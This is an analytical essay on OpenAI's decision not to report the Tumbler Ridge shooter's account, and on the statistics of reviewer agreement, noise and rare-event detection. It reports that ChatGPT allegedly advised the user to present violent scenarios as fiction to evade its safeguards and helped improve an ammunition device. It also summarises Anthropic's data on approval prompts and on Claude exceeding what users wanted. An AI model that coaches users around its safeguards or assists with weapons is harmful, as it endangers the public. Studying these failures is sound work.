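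The obvious remedy is to review old cases whenever the criteria change. Solomon said that Altman had agreed in March to do this, and to report any case that met the new standard to the RCMP. An OpenAI spokesperson described other steps but did not specifically confirm that one, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. A review would also show how many earlier dismissals the new criteria would reverse. That share would suggest whether the change was a small adjustment (one case in a thousand, say) or a different policy (one in five).

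OpenAI's claim that it would refer the account today is hard to weigh, because the people who made it knew what Van Rootselaar had done and were very unlikely to tell a minister that they would still not report her. The test also still contains the word "imminent". If it covers an account whose owner attacked eight months later, the word must now mean something much looser than it apparently did in June 2025, and new reviewers need to know how loose. After the letter, Solomon said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for putting the commitments into practice, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

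### Reasons not to call the police

The decision was more defensible than it looks now. OpenAI has said that respect for the user's privacy supported it. British Columbia answers that the company's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public. That is a good reply to any suggestion that OpenAI could not report the account, but being allowed to call the police did not in itself give the company a reason to call them about this user.

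Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised a broader objection, telling BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting thresholds could harm privacy and that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them. The commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are different because their makers design them to be agreeable and persuasive. Geist's comparison with email is strongest against a law that would push companies to monitor more. It is weaker here because OpenAI was already scanning the chats and its staff had already read them.

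Mistaken referrals also do harm. Police may visit a teenager who writes dark fiction or says something vile after a bad day at school, and such visits occasionally go badly wrong. Edelson PC, the law firm representing the families, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting "or only the risk of over-reporting". The question is fair, but after a massacre it is easy to make the opposite mistake and consider only the attacks that a referral might have stopped.

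The size of the problem depends on how rare real attackers are among flagged users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 users flagged for violence in a year and that five of those users later attack someone.

| Criteria (all figures invented) | Attackers referred, of 5 | Share of harmless users referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0.5% | 50 |
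| Flexible | 4 | 3% | 300 |

The flexible criteria catch two more attackers but produce 250 more mistaken referrals, or 125 for each attacker. A referral does not always stop an attack, and if the police manage to prevent one in ten, there are 1,250 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 125 mistaken referrals to stop a school shooting, but it is less obvious whether 1,250 would be acceptable. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and most of them probably concerned people who would not have attacked anyone. This does not make the referrals wrong, since the police can look into a case without forcing their way into someone's home.

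British Columbia states in its complaint that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a June 2025 report about a teenager's violent chats. The police might have learned things that OpenAI could not. According to The Decoder, Van Rootselaar also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. A company sees only what a user does on its own service, which is a reason to refer some cases to the police even when the company's own evidence looks inconclusive.

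Hindsight also distorts how people judge the decision. Readers of the June 2025 chats now know what happened later, but the reviewers had to compare them with alarming chats from other users, most of whom presumably did nothing. A fair judgment would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally bad that summer, and neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post gives that number.

OpenAI offered other figures in November, when it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Infobae, its lawyers said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. These figures support the argument that the attack was hard to foresee. They are less relevant to the referral decision, because they extend well past the June ban and so must include messages that the reviewers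 had not seen. The argument about the school is also in tension with the new criteria, which allow a referral even when a user never mentions a target.

Hindsight does not explain all the criticism of the decision, though. If the *Journal's* sources are right, some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, when they did not know what would happen. That is better evidence against the decision than anything said since the shooting, but it would be more persuasive if we knew how often the same employees had urged a referral for someone who turned out to be harmless.

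### What outsiders could check

For months, almost nobody outside OpenAI and the RCMP could read the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 21 September that the province had asked OpenAI for the chat history and that the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she said, according to Weichel's report.

Journalists have reported some of what the conversations contained. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. A second article, in November, reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device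 she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If these reports are accurate, they are damning about the chatbot. Assessing the referral decision would also require knowing which of the exchanges the reviewers had available in June 2025 and which came later, on the account that OpenAI had not noticed.

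Canada's AI Safety Institute was in a better position to examine the human step. Solomon announced in April that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines these safety systems except the companies that profit from the technology. The institute's access was an exception, but it seems to have published no findings by early December.

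OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's full chat history sealed, arguing in part that disclosure could affect the RCMP's investigation. The province and the local school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages. On 3 December 2026, US federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs made public with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders should therefore be able to judge for themselves whether the June 2025 messages showed a credible threat. But the logs contain only what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, so the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal records to learn what the reviewers recommended, which criteria they used and who,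 if anyone, overruled them.

It is also unclear what legal standard applies. Global News wrote in February that Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, and Eby wanted a single national threshold because he did not trust companies to set their own. In November, after her party had lost power, Sharma was still calling on her successors to press Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. She also asked the incoming premier to confirm that the province would continue its lawsuit.

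In California, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. According to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), the company, which by then faced 41 lawsuits, told the court on 18 November that it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats. It also invokes the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September it had asked for the cases to be tried in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, and Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December. Sharma answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

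## How often reviewers disagree, and what the disagreement means

About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed Van Rootselaar's account, and only some of them urged the company to call the police. The case may have been unusually hard, or OpenAI's staff may disagree about most alarming accounts. To find out, someone would have to give several reviewers the same large batch of cases, have them decide without conferring, and count how often their decisions match. Researchers calculate this inter-rater agreement in several ways, and the same two reviewers' agreement can be rated excellent or mediocre depending on the method.

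### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers make the same decision. Suppose reviewers A and B separately read the same 1,000 flagged accounts and decide which users to refer to the police.

| | B refers | B does not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A does not refer | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

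Reviewers A and B agree on 940 of 1,000 accounts, so raw agreement is 94%. Nearly all of this agreement comes from the 920 accounts that neither wanted to refer. At least one reviewer wanted to refer the other 80, and they agreed on only 20 of those. B would refer just 40% of the users whom A refers.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects raw agreement for chance:

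κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer referred their usual number of accounts but picked them at random. A and B each refer 5%, so p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random picking would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers.

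Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the decisions among the cases. For A and B these are 0.06 and about 0.095, so alpha is also about 0.37. The two measures often give nearly the same value when two reviewers make a yes-or-no decision. Alpha is more flexible because it can handle any number of reviewers, missing decisions, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended a value of at least 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, according to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026). The alpha for A and B is far below both thresholds, even though they agree 94% of the time.

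Raw agreement and kappa differ in this way whenever the harm is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two reviewers each refer 80% of dangerous users and 5% of harmless ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. Only the share of dangerous users changes between the rows below, not the reviewers' skill.

| Dangerous users among those flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on users whom either would refer |
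|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 61% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 8% |

When almost everyone is harmless, two reviewers who dismiss nearly every case will agree nearly every time, whether or not they can recognise danger. The agreement expected by chance is then close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to bring the observed agreement down to that level.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports an extreme case of high agreement with low kappa. Five language models sorted 6,675 requests for malicious code into two categories. In four of the eight collections, more than 99% of the requests fell into one category. Pairs of models agreed on between 85% and 99% of the items in those collections, yet kappa was about zero or slightly below. Young and Moody trace this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, and they report both kappa and percentage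 agreement.

So a low kappa on a rare harm does not show that the reviewers are careless. But it is also more than a quirk of the formula, because the figures in the last column of the table fall too, and that column is about the people who might get a visit from the police. A company that wanted to be clear about its reviewers could publish the four counts in the middle of the first table.

### What the studies found

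Most published figures come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, or from annotators recruited by researchers. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired 34 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Three workers labelled each post separately, and six language models labelled the same posts using the same definitions. The table gives averages for pairs of workers and pairs of models.

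| Category | People: raw agreement | People: kappa | Models: raw agreement | Models: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 83% | 0.43 | 91% | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 91% | 0.32 | 95% | 0.62 |
| Sensationalism | 68% | 0.23 | 83% | 0.60 |
| Speculation | 68% | 0.21 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Satire | 92% | 0.16 | 94% | 0.53 |

Satire has the highest raw agreement among people and the lowest kappa, because the workers rarely used the label and seldom used it on the same posts.

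In the paper's main comparison, mean alpha was 0.62 for people and 0.70 for models. The figure for people overstates their overall agreement because it averages only the best-agreeing group of workers in each category. Across all the groups, alpha was between 0.11 and 0.21 for every category except conspiracy. The figure for models also comes from selected combinations. The models' higher agreement doesn't mean that they were right more often. When Wang and colleagues compared majority votes of three models with majority votes of the workers, kappa averaged 0.62 for conspiracy but only 0.23 for satire.

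These workers had good records on the platform, and the researchers had tightened the entry requirements after earlier recruits carelessly answered all true or all false. Even so, the workers had no training beyond the definitions and spent about 28 seconds on a post, presumably less time than trust-and-safety staff take to decide whether to call the police.

For a larger collection of judgments, *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers then discarded the work of 19 raters who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings. About 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A company running a safeguard can't simply discard a rushed reviewer's decisions,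 because it has already acted on them by the time anyone notices the rushing.

Everyone rated the same conversations, so any difference between their ratings comes from the raters. A Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, estimates each rater's severity separately from how alarming each conversation is. Applied to the 36,400 ratings, it shows a gap between groups. Asian raters judged 39.1% of conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7% and all others 33.9%, while age and gender made little difference. There were only 21 Asian and 25 white raters, so these percentages may reflect the particular people more than the groups. But they show that a conversation's chance of an "unsafe" rating depended noticeably on who read it.

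Reviewers agree somewhat more when they apply a written policy. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 when they went by personal opinion on what to remove and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's published standards, still well short of Krippendorff's minimum. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar 0.50 for its own annotators. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) compared three collections of posts that each had three human labels. Average kappa between people ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. All three annotators agreed on 87% of the posts in the Spanish collection and about 70% in each of the two English ones.

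Experts can agree much more closely on a narrow question. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters separately judged the same 20 posts on a four-level clinical scale for suicide risk, and each pair reached a kappa of about 0.94 to 0.96. However, the sample was small, and the calculation counted disagreements between neighbouring levels as minor. Each pair chose different levels for two or three posts. One rater alone labelled the other 496 posts in the collection.

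Clinicians agreed less about ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, and The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) puts agreement among the experts who rated answers at 71% to 77%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers the raters found acceptable. If they accepted half, 74% agreement, the midpoint of the range, would mean a kappa of 0.48, but if they accepted four-fifths, kappa would be only 0.19.

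No comparable figure seems to be public for the professional reviewers who decide bans and referrals. Aroyo's team used in-house trust-and-safety experts, but one expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five then verified the label, so these were not six independent judgments. Trained staff with a shared guideline would probably agree more often than crowd workers on the same cases, but the cases that reach them are harder.

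### Bias and noise

Agreement statistics measure only part of what can go wrong. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate two kinds of error. Bias is the error that reviewers share on average. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. If many reviewers score the same case, and one squares each reviewer's error and takes the average, the result is

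mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Over many cases, noise has three parts:

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise arises because some reviewers are stricter than others overall. One reviewer might refer 8% of accounts while a colleague refers 3% of similar accounts. Stable pattern noise arises because reviewers consistently differ in how they judge particular kinds of case. One may take threats against former partners very seriously and fantasies about schools much less seriously, while another does the reverse. Occasion noise is variation within one reviewer, who might decide the same case differently after lunch or at the end of a night shift.

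Suppose reviewers score risk from 0 to 100 and their scores are on average 6 points too low. Level noise is 4 points, stable pattern noise is 5 and occasion noise is 3. The squared noise is 16 + 25 + 9 = 50 and the squared bias is 36, so the mean squared error is 86, and noise contributes more to the error than bias does.

Reviewers A and B from the first table each referred 50 accounts, so there is no level noise between them, but they agreed on only 20 of those accounts. A manager who compared their referral rates would conclude that they were interchangeable. Their disagreement is all pattern or occasion noise, which the manager could detect only by giving both of them the same accounts.

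A company can easily count how often its reviewers disagree, even if it never learns which users were dangerous. When two reviewers disagree about an account, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. Bias is harder to measure because the company has to know the right answers, since two reviewers who make exactly the same mistakes still have a kappa of 1, the score for perfect agreement.

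Organisations also tend to underestimate noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company in which two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55%, about five times what most people expected. The underwriters rarely priced the same case, so their ordinary work didn't reveal the difference. Reviewers who work alone through separate queues also have little chance to notice how much they disagree.

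### Error or a difference of view

Calling reviewers' disagreement "noise" assumes that they ought to agree, and researchers dispute this. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) treats ratings as measurements with systematic errors. Some raters are too severe, and others show centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. The paper recommends a version of the Rasch model to separate the quality of the rated items from the raters' habits.

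Piot and colleagues object that kappa presupposes a single correct answer and penalises every disagreement equally, although people may read a post differently because of their culture or their view of the speaker's intent. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons people give for their ratings. They asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images and analysed 5,372 of their written comments. One image came from a request for red paint over a sleeping man. In the responses shown, 28 raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful. One rater commented that people would see blood stains unless they had read the explanation. Both judgments were reasonable, since the picture looks violent on its own and fairly innocent beside the request. The instructions could have specified whether to rate the image alone or together with the request.

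People may also mean different things by the same score. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) examines how raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities use a severity scale. If one group avoids the top of the scale, a 3 from that group may express as much concern as a 4 from another, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from how the groups use the scale. Correcting for that difference statistically seems appropriate.

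Correcting for severity is riskier when raters really do see different things. Without known answers to anchor it, a Rasch model can measure a rater's severity only relative to the other raters. A strict rater who notices something most of her colleagues miss will look too severe, and the correction will discount her warnings. A rater from the community where a conversation takes place may well know whether a phrase is a joke or a threat, so her disagreement with the others can be information about the case as well as an opinion.

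The two readings lead to different safeguards. If disagreement is error, the company should tighten its definitions, train reviewers together, and count a rise in agreement as success. If it is a legitimate difference of view, the company should recruit reviewers from varied backgrounds, record how they split, and worry when agreement gets too high. But even when reviewers split, the company must either refer a user to the police or not. Even if A and B both hold reasonable views, it is hard to defend a system in which what happens to a user depends on which of them happened to open the file.

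Disagreements about referrals are easier to handle once it is clear whether they concern facts or values. Whether the man with the parking question intends to hurt his former manager is a question of fact, so if two reviewers disagree about it, at least one is mistaken, even if nobody ever learns the answer. How many novelists the police should visit to stop one attack is a question of values, and sensible people will keep disagreeing about it. The company can settle that question for all its reviewers in its guideline. If it doesn't, each reviewer will settle it separately, and the differences between their decisions will look like noise even though nobody has made a mistake.

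### Classifiers disagree too

Giving the decision to software would not eliminate disagreement, because classifiers from different companies differ a great deal from each other. A single learned classifier does have little or no occasion noise, since it normally returns the same answer when given the same text and settings.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built the hateful ones by combining 125 groups with standard insults and calls to action, and each system scored the same text. Average scores for these sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943.

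These averages partly reflect different scales. Mistral's service seems to flag text above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would lead to opposite decisions in the two systems. Comparing raw scores can therefore overstate or understate the disagreement over actual decisions.

The results for friendly sentences are harder to dismiss. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them about 0.02. When a sentence praised black people but used a racial slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.018 and 0.142. Some systems' scores seem to depend mainly on the group or the slur, and others' on the sentiment of the whole sentence. This is a stable pattern difference, much like the one between two reviewers who worry about different kinds of threat.

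Fasching and Lelkes used models that newer ones have since replaced, and they deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech. Those models were in roughly the same position as the annotators who judged Facebook posts by personal opinion. A shared policy would probably have reduced their disagreement, but it would not have eliminated it, since Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 still disagreed about some Bluesky posts when given the full policy.

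Commercial services for advertisers show a similar spread on real text. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* compares three companies that label news articles as safe or unsafe to advertise beside. Agreement between pairs of companies, measured by alpha, was 0.19, 0.42 and 0.53. One company labeled articles unsafe more often than the others, but according to the paper this does not explain all the disagreement.

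Disagreement between classifiers, though, affects users differently from disagreement between reviewers. A company normally runs one classifier on everybody, so two users who write the same thing get the same result. Chance matters only when the company chooses its supplier. After that, any quirks of the chosen classifier become a consistent bias, which the company can't detect by comparing the classifier's decisions with each other.

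### Several reviewers and a vote

The usual remedy for disagreement is to have several people decide each case. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes three reviewers per tweet for this reason. Averaging the scores of n independent reviewers divides the squared noise by n but does nothing to the bias:

mean squared error of the panel = bias² + noise² / n

In the invented department with a squared bias of 36 and squared noise of 50, one reviewer has a mean squared error of 86. A panel of three reduces it to about 53 and a panel of ten to 41, but no panel can reduce it below 36.

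Voting on a yes-or-no decision works in a similar way, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. The table gives the chance that a majority is right if reviewers decide independently.

| Chance that one reviewer is right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |

A majority vote corrects occasional mistakes on cases that most reviewers get right, but it also overrules the few who are right when most are wrong. If most reviewers don't recognise an extremist group's coded language, for example, a panel of five is more likely to miss it than a single reviewer.

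The DICES data suggest how large a shared bias can be. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority vote of 104 crowd raters with the label from trust-and-safety experts and found that the two differed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. If each rater had independently had a 60% chance of matching the experts on every conversation, the majority would have differed from them on only about 2%. The raters must therefore have shared a view of what counts as unsafe that differed from the experts' view.

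This doesn't prove the crowd was wrong. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied company policy where the crowd applied common sense. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary ones. But if the experts' standard is the one the company wants, a vote of 104 people didn't meet it, and a vote of three is unlikely to do better.

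Larger panels also bring diminishing returns. In simulated teams drawn from the DICES raters, average reliability rose from 62.2% with three members to 65.8% with six and 70.3% with ten. More diverse teams were also more reliable, but larger teams tended to be more diverse, so the effects of size and diversity are hard to separate.

Panels of models have the same limits. In the election study, Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models generally matched the human consensus better than single models did, particularly when the models came from different companies. But for hate speech, GPT-4o alone reached a kappa of 0.46 with the human majority, while the three-model panels averaged 0.43. Panels of five were slightly worse than panels of three. Models that learned from much of the same text probably share many of their mistakes.

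Panel members' judgments can also become less independent when they talk to each other. The raters in *Beyond the Flag* could not see one another's judgments, but in the debate at OpenAI, the earlier speakers or the most senior person may have swayed the rest. If each employee had first written down a recommendation alone, the company would have had something closer to a dozen independent opinions, and a record of how they divided.

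A company also has to choose how many votes it needs before it acts. If it refers a user to the police only when both A and B vote to, it will refer 20 of the 1,000 accounts. If either vote is enough, it will refer 80, even though the reviewers and the guideline are the same. A company that fears misses more than false alarms might reasonably require only one vote.

It could also pass the 60 split cases to someone more senior, as Facebook did when two contractors disagreed about a post. Disagreement is an easy way to identify accounts that deserve a closer look, but relying on it would miss the accounts that both reviewers wrongly dismissed, which remain among the 920.

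## How fatigue, rarity and time change a reviewer's decisions

Reviewers A and B disagreed on 60 of their 1,000 accounts. If A reviewed the same accounts again a month later, she would probably change some of her own decisions. This inconsistency, called occasion noise, has several possible causes. She may be tired, or she may have read hundreds of harmless chats in a row and stopped expecting a real threat. Her idea of a threat may have widened because clear examples have become rare. Her decision on one case may also have affected the next.

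A manager needs to know which of these is happening, because they lead to different errors.

| Cause | What changes | Error it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | The reviewer puts less effort into each case | Disputed |
| Rarity of harm | She stops looking sooner and wants stronger evidence | Misses |
| A widening concept | Milder cases start to look harmful | False alarms |
| The previous case | She expects a change, or compares the two cases | Either |

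Drift is a gradual change in how a reviewer or team decides the same kind of case. A team can drift together without noticing, because its members still agree with each other.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

A large recent experiment on this subject involved users, not trained reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a version of Claude that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a learned classifier handles approval instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026 and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

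The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

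Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that got past the classifier (6 of 116) and about 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

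That 5% should not be applied to OpenAI's reviewers. They receive escalated cases because something looked wrong, whereas these testers met the dangerous command without warning in a stream of harmless ones.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% of those that came early in a session to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. They may have grown tired, or they may have learned from approving fifty harmless prompts that approving is safe. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the moment of the test at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

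Data from real users are consistent with this. Users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts, which does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse Claude when the question is less frequent and easier to have an opinion about. The gap alone is weak evidence about vigilance, though, because someone can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach.

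Many users have also stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting Claude run some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People may thus remove a human approval step if it prompts them too often.

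The headline comparison warrants caution. The testers were not trust-and-safety staff and were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. The company reports a gap in real use as well. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

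The classifier looks less impressive on real mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post says the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August experiment measured how people behave after dozens of routine prompts, so it probably shows fairly well how people click through approvals but not what a careful person can do.

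### When harmful cases are rare

Psychologists studied the effect of rarity long before chatbots. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures contained one, people missed about 30%. The tools were no harder to see, but people had become used to answering "no".

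Part of this shift is reasonable. A reviewer who weighs evidence correctly should refer a user only if

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here L is how many times more likely the evidence is to come from a dangerous user than from a harmless one, and p is the share of dangerous users in the reviewer's queue. If missing a dangerous user is as bad as flagging a harmless one, L must exceed 1 to justify a flag when p is 50%, but must exceed 99 when p is 1%.

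To see how much this matters, imagine that every chat has an alarm score. The scores follow a bell curve for each group, and dangerous users average two standard deviations more than harmless ones. A reviewer who follows the formula, with equal costs, would then produce these results:

| Dangerous users in the queue | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
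| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

She tells the two groups apart equally well in every row, and only her threshold changes. Most people would reject the last row because they consider a missed shooting much worse than a mistaken police visit. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a mistaken visit, she should use the same threshold at 1% as in the first row, but then she would refer 158 of the 990 harmless users in every 1,000. If a company doesn't tell its reviewers how to weigh the two errors, their thresholds will depend on the mix of cases in the queue.

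The effect appears in trained professionals as well as in students in laboratories. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, found that expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained security officers also miss rare targets.

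Reviewers may also miss a particular kind of harm because it is rare. Players of an airport-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees angry threats against former partners every day may therefore overlook the one user asking about a town's water supply.

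Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many of these misses are hasty answers that people can correct if given the chance. An "are you sure?" button on dismissals would be a simple way to catch them. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the option to correct an answer helps mainly in easy searches and does not remove the effect of rarity in difficult ones. Reading several evenings of chat for signs of a plan is presumably a difficult search. Nearly all of this research used pictures rather than text, so the size of the effect could be quite different for chat reviewers.

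Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't help, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed, partly because rarity affects both readers in the same way, so they tend to miss the same targets.

A more promising method is to raise the apparent rate of harm with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers that a company places in a reviewer's queue without notice and can also use to measure accuracy. Airports already do something similar when they project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students searched for particular letters among similar ones. In one experiment, each student searched 150 displays,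 20% of which contained a target. In a second round, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained one. Detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not change significantly.

The extra displays did not help the students find every target, however. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, and some of them saw extra displays that always contained the same letter. These students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew their gaze towards shapes like the seeded letter. If a company seeds its queue only with school-shooting threats, its reviewers may therefore get better at noticing those threats but remain just as likely to overlook a poisoning.

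Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They added enough fake targets to raise the overall target rate from 4% to 44%, and told participants they were doing so because a hospital could hardly deceive its radiologists. In their first experiment, the average time participants spent on displays where they reported no target rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. But in a second experiment with more realistic images, hits and false alarms both rose. Participants had become more willing to report a target without becoming clearly better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. A company that is mainly worried about misses might still find this useful.

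Adding fake dangerous cases would also give reviewers much more work. In a queue of 1,000 cases of which 10 are dangerous, raising the share of dangerous cases to 10% takes 100 fakes, and raising it to 44% takes about 770. A short burst of fakes every Monday morning would not be enough because, as Chen and Howe note, the effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

### When clear examples disappear

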